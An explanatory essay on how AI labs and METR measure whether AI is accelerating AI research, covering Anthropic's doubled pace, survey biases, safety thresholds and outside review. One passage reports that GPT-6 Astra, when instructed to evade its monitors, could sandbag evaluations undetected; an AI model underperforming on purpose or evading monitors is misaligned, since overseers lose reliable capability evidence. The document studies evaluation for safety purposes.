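A success rate can't show whether a company's models are improving faster, because agents might be completing tasks that weren't slowing research down. METR tried to measure the pace of improvement directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took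 no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. News reports such as AP (2026) led with the doubling, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, an important limit because agents do best on those.

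The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To estimate the change in pace, METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The estimated speedup was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic's models made about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. The estimate included unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could see an unchanged pace apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

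Few people had expected so much acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How firm the doubling is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only one way of analysing the scores. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. One such choice is where to put the break between the old pace and the new one. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos, found that moving the break changed Anthropic's measured acceleration from 1.86 to 4.28.

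Suppose an index starts at 100 and gains five points every six months, reaching 115 after a year and a half. Then one very strong model raises it to 130 at the two-year mark, and six months later it reaches 135. An analyst at the two-year mark who puts the break just before the jump would find that the pace of progress had tripled, from 10 points a year to 30. Six months later, the same calculation would show that it had doubled. The analyst can tell only from the results of more models whether the pace has really changed or one unusually good model has raised the index.

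*Over eight months of progress in two* also suggested that the jump might be temporary if Mythos was simply a larger class of model, and that Anthropic might tune its models more for its internal benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But when it included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also warns that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic's models are close to the top score on more and more of the benchmarks.

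Readers can't settle these questions because METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and said it aimed to protect information that could help other developers. METR lists the kinds of evidence it saw, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but does not disclose their contents. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

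METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

The redactions matter because small differences in wording can change what the public learns. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. Both versions fit the evidence, but readers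 of the public one could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, this means that if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Its reasons for the 80% figure are redacted.

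The estimate concerns AI as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human direction, though researchers reported "signs of life". Agents that are poor independent researchers can therefore still speed up a company's research a great deal if they take over the coding and monitoring that used to delay people with good ideas.

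### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in capability gains. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

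The 88% is the share of code changes that involved a person, while OpenAI's 46% is the share of delegated tasks that agents finished alone, so the two figures are compatible. A change that needed one sentence of direction would count toward the 88%, even if the agent had saved a programmer three days.

A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI much more credit. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, attributes Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement based on his remarks. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that DeepMind was no longer a frontier AI lab, so Kavukcuoglu had a good reason to present its recent progress as the start of something bigger.

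His remarks and the October report could both be right. Suppose people's ideas raised the index by ten points last year but raise it by only seven this year because good ideas have become harder to find. If AI adds the other three points, it is responsible for 30% of the progress, and the index rises as fast as before. DeepMind may also have changed its methods since it collected the October data. We can't tell from an interview which explanation is right, and the steady index is better evidence than the interview about the period it covers.

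### What a doubled pace would require

If AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because researchers find better methods, which make each unit of compute go further. If only the second source speeds up, it has to make up for the first:

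required speed-up in methods = 2 + c/s

Here c is the usual rate of progress from training compute and s is the usual rate from better methods. The answer is 2.5 if compute normally contributes half as much as methods, and 3 if they contribute equally.

Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling the rate of progress with the same compute then takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher does ten days' thinking, typing and reading in one, which helps more than hiring nine colleagues for each researcher.

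Cotra notes that this tenfold estimate agrees surprisingly well with the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report. But the match is weak evidence for either number, because the calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as compute, tripling progress would take only about five times the labour, and if it mattered half as much, it would take 27 times. At the lower end of METR's range, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, Cotra's method gives a labour speed-up of only two to three times before the adjustment for harder ideas.

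### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

The figure of 12 also depends on people knowing how long their work would have taken without AI. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

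Those tools are far behind today's, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps now. It is still relevant to self-reports, because experienced people were wrong even about whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down on work they had just done. One explanation is that waiting for an agent feels easier than typing, so the time seems shorter.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median change of 3 times in their speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. The two can differ because someone who produces charts five times as fast may spend the time saved on unneeded charts. METR gives tentative reasons to think that even these answers are too high. The same month, in its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because of the survey's small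 sample and the way it framed the questions.

An earlier figure from Anthropic, a fourfold gain in employee productivity, had the same problem. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers what such a gain would mean. On the strictest reading, Anthropic would value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without them, including in meetings. Redwood thought a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee who answers "four times" may be thinking only of coding.

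New trials could check this, but they have become harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents newer data on software developers, which pointed towards a speed-up. By then many developers were unwilling to work without AI, and some held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it, which makes AI look less useful than it is. For example, if AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, a trial that leaves out every task it speeds up will show no speed-up.

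## Which decisions rest on these measurements?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy of strengthening their safeguards once AI can do enough of the work of improving AI. They fear that a model that can do this could make other dangerous capabilities arrive faster than people can prepare for them, especially if someone stole it. The companies therefore use measurements of research ability to help decide how closely to guard a model and whether they may release it.

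### Where each company draws the line

The table gives the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version).

| Developer | Threshold for the pace of progress | Threshold for what a model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "double the rate of progress", plausibly due in large part to automation | "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |
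| Google | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" through use of the model | "fully automate the work of any team" improving AI at Google, at similar cost |
| OpenAI, High | None | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A superhuman research scientist |

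Meeting either condition in the row is enough to cross Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold, while Google treats its two conditions as separate levels. The thresholds differ widely. If AI tripled the pace of progress, that would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. Google puts no number on "substantially", which leaves it more room for judgement.

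Anthropic's doubling means two years of progress in one. Cotra's calculation showed that this takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. If more computing power and better methods together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, they would have to bring an 81-fold gain in that time. The interval around METR's October estimate for Anthropic includes values above and below this threshold.

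Each company responds differently when a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Google recommends stronger protection against model theft at the acceleration level, and stronger still at the automation level. It also requires a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases such a model or uses it internally for high-risk work such as automating AI research. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

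### What counts as evidence

Google accepts its own rate of progress as evidence, alongside tests. For most dangerous capabilities, it assumes that outsiders may work harder than its testers did to get the best out of a model. But it doesn't expect anyone to work harder than Google at using its models for AI research, so a lack of speedup in its own research is informative about what the models can do. The steady capability index that Google DeepMind reported in October is evidence of this kind.

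OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports five tests, including one built from 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, which was below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Each bug is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so a little luck could move a model across such a threshold.

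In another test, the agent has to shorten the training of a small language model. OpenAI cautions that success doesn't show that the agent can design and run training at full scale. A low score would still be useful, because a model that can't improve a small training run is unlikely to manage a large one.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

If the leaf agent finds the duplicated plants in its training folder without help, it has shown that it can find them. If it misses them, it may lack the ability, it may have stopped too early, or the harness may have hidden some of the files. Ruling the ability out therefore takes more work than confirming it, because an evaluator has to exclude the other explanations.

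OpenAI first announced that it could not "rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity, and later confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. In one test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working attack within 12 hours. One success like that is strong evidence of ability, but a failed attempt would have left open whether Astra could have succeeded with 24 hours.

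Evaluators usually rule out a large capability by testing a smaller one that it requires. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can do an entry-level researcher's job. A model that can do the job would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and a model that can't would pass 20% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it can do the job drops to about 0.14%. If it passes, the chance rises to 35%, and the evaluator needs a harder test.

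A benchmark is saturated when models score close to the maximum. Suppose models improve until even those that can't do the job pass this test 95% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that a model can do the job from 10% to only 10.4%. The evaluator can also no longer use the test to rule that ability out, because that depended on the model failing.

Failing a test is also weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being detected.

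### Anthropic's February argument

Anthropic had already run into saturated tests by February 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was "very low". The reasons given were that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, and that AI research could serve as an early proxy for other fields. Anthropic was most worried about lasting changes in the global balance of power, including AI systems with dangerous goals taking control.

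| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard software repairs from SWE-bench Verified | Solved 21.24 on average |
| Internal machine-learning tasks | At or near the maximum on most |
| Scaled-down internal research projects | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out entry-level ability |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Reported as none believing that it met the threshold |
| Pace of model improvement | Relatively steady, but with low confidence |

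The two sets of internal tasks could no longer rule anything out, and the person who designed the tests had set the 0.6 limit by judgement. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey about whether better tools and a better harness could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. This was a sensible question, since a model that can't replace the most junior researchers can't replace all of them. In an update to its policy page that month, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

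Staff said they had doubts because the model couldn't manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself, lacked taste, and had trouble revising its plans when it learned something new. Experts later found much the same weaknesses in the papers that Opus 4.8 wrote for the CRUX study.

### METR's review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish that.

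Part of the problem was the choice of answers. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers everything from 0 to just under 50%. If all sixteen had thought there was a 30% chance, which is not very low, Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. Surveying more people wouldn't have fixed this. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

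METR also criticised the survey's size and framing. The survey's title included the safety level that the answers could trigger, and the most important question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered both issues minor and unlikely to change the conclusion. It was more concerned that the answers were coarse and that people may not be able to judge AI's effect on their own work, since developers in its 2025 trial had misjudged their speed-up.

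Five of the sixteen had initially chosen an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But it didn't follow up with the other eleven, which can bias the count. If two people in each group had misread the question, correcting all four answers would leave five people on the higher-risk side, while correcting only those in the first group would leave three. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

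One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact, fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR called this a significant issue in its original review, but left the point out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

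Anthropic's argument had two gaps that better survey answers would not have closed. Anthropic gave no evidence that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, which METR thought likely but wanted to see supported. Anthropic also treated the absence of full automation as enough to support its conclusion. METR pointed out that AI could do all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, and that this could speed up progress enormously. This was a realistic concern, because METR's October assessment at Anthropic found a large speed-up from AI that still needed human direction.

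METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6 in April, but Anthropic couldn't have had a record of public use when it decided to release the model, and it would never have one for a model it used only internally.

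### The EU's Code of Practice

Each company chose its own thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

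The Code lists automated AI research as a capability that can contribute to the risks, not as a separate risk, and its definition of loss of control mentions AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI. The same list includes "self-reasoning", a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, including whether someone is testing it. Self-reasoning in this sense has more to do with evaluation awareness than with checking whether an answer is right.

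Signatories must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and try to bring out the models' full abilities. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator. But they set their own risk levels. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices align with the Code and with California's transparency law. It sets levels for the Code's four risks but no separate ones for automated research.

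### Outside evaluators and confidential information

METR's review is a good argument for outside evaluation. METR learned of the missing answer by corresponding with Anthropic, and nobody could have discovered it from the public document. But the review was limited because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic didn't veto it or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to let developers redact sensitive information but not block a review.

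Companies still have a lot of control over whether such reviews take place. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the company both concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and significantly redacts the public report. If it wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the policy doesn't require the review that might have caught the mistake. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review anyway, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

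Critics have raised similar concerns about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluator, and calls for independent bodies to decide when a model crosses a threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement.

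Anthropic argues that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. It won't commit to its strictest recommendations on its own, because developers with weaker protections could then determine how fast AI develops. The same reasoning supports mandatory disclosure. A company that publishes its evidence voluntarily helps its competitors and gets nothing in return, but a rule would make them publish theirs too. Companies can also rewrite voluntary policies whenever they want, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

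Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Details of how agents speed up model training could help competitors, and details of security measures could help a thief. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for these reasons, as well as for legal obligations and personal privacy. To compensate, Anthropic shows outside reviewers nearly everything, removing only what the law or its legal rights require, and has them state publicly whether the redacted material matters to their disagreements.

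How well this works depends on how much is redacted. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, except where noted, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. METR's October assessment of Anthropic was much more heavily redacted, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

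However, much of what was missing in February was not a trade secret. The survey's wording, its answer options and the number of people who chose each one before and after the follow-up would not help anyone train a model. A law could require developers to publish these details for any survey or test they use to rule out a capability, along with the result that would have changed their decision. It would be better for the law not to name particular benchmarks, because they go out of date quickly. By September, OpenAI had replaced one of its self-improvement tests because models were close to the maximum score, and another because some of its problems were impossible to solve under test conditions.
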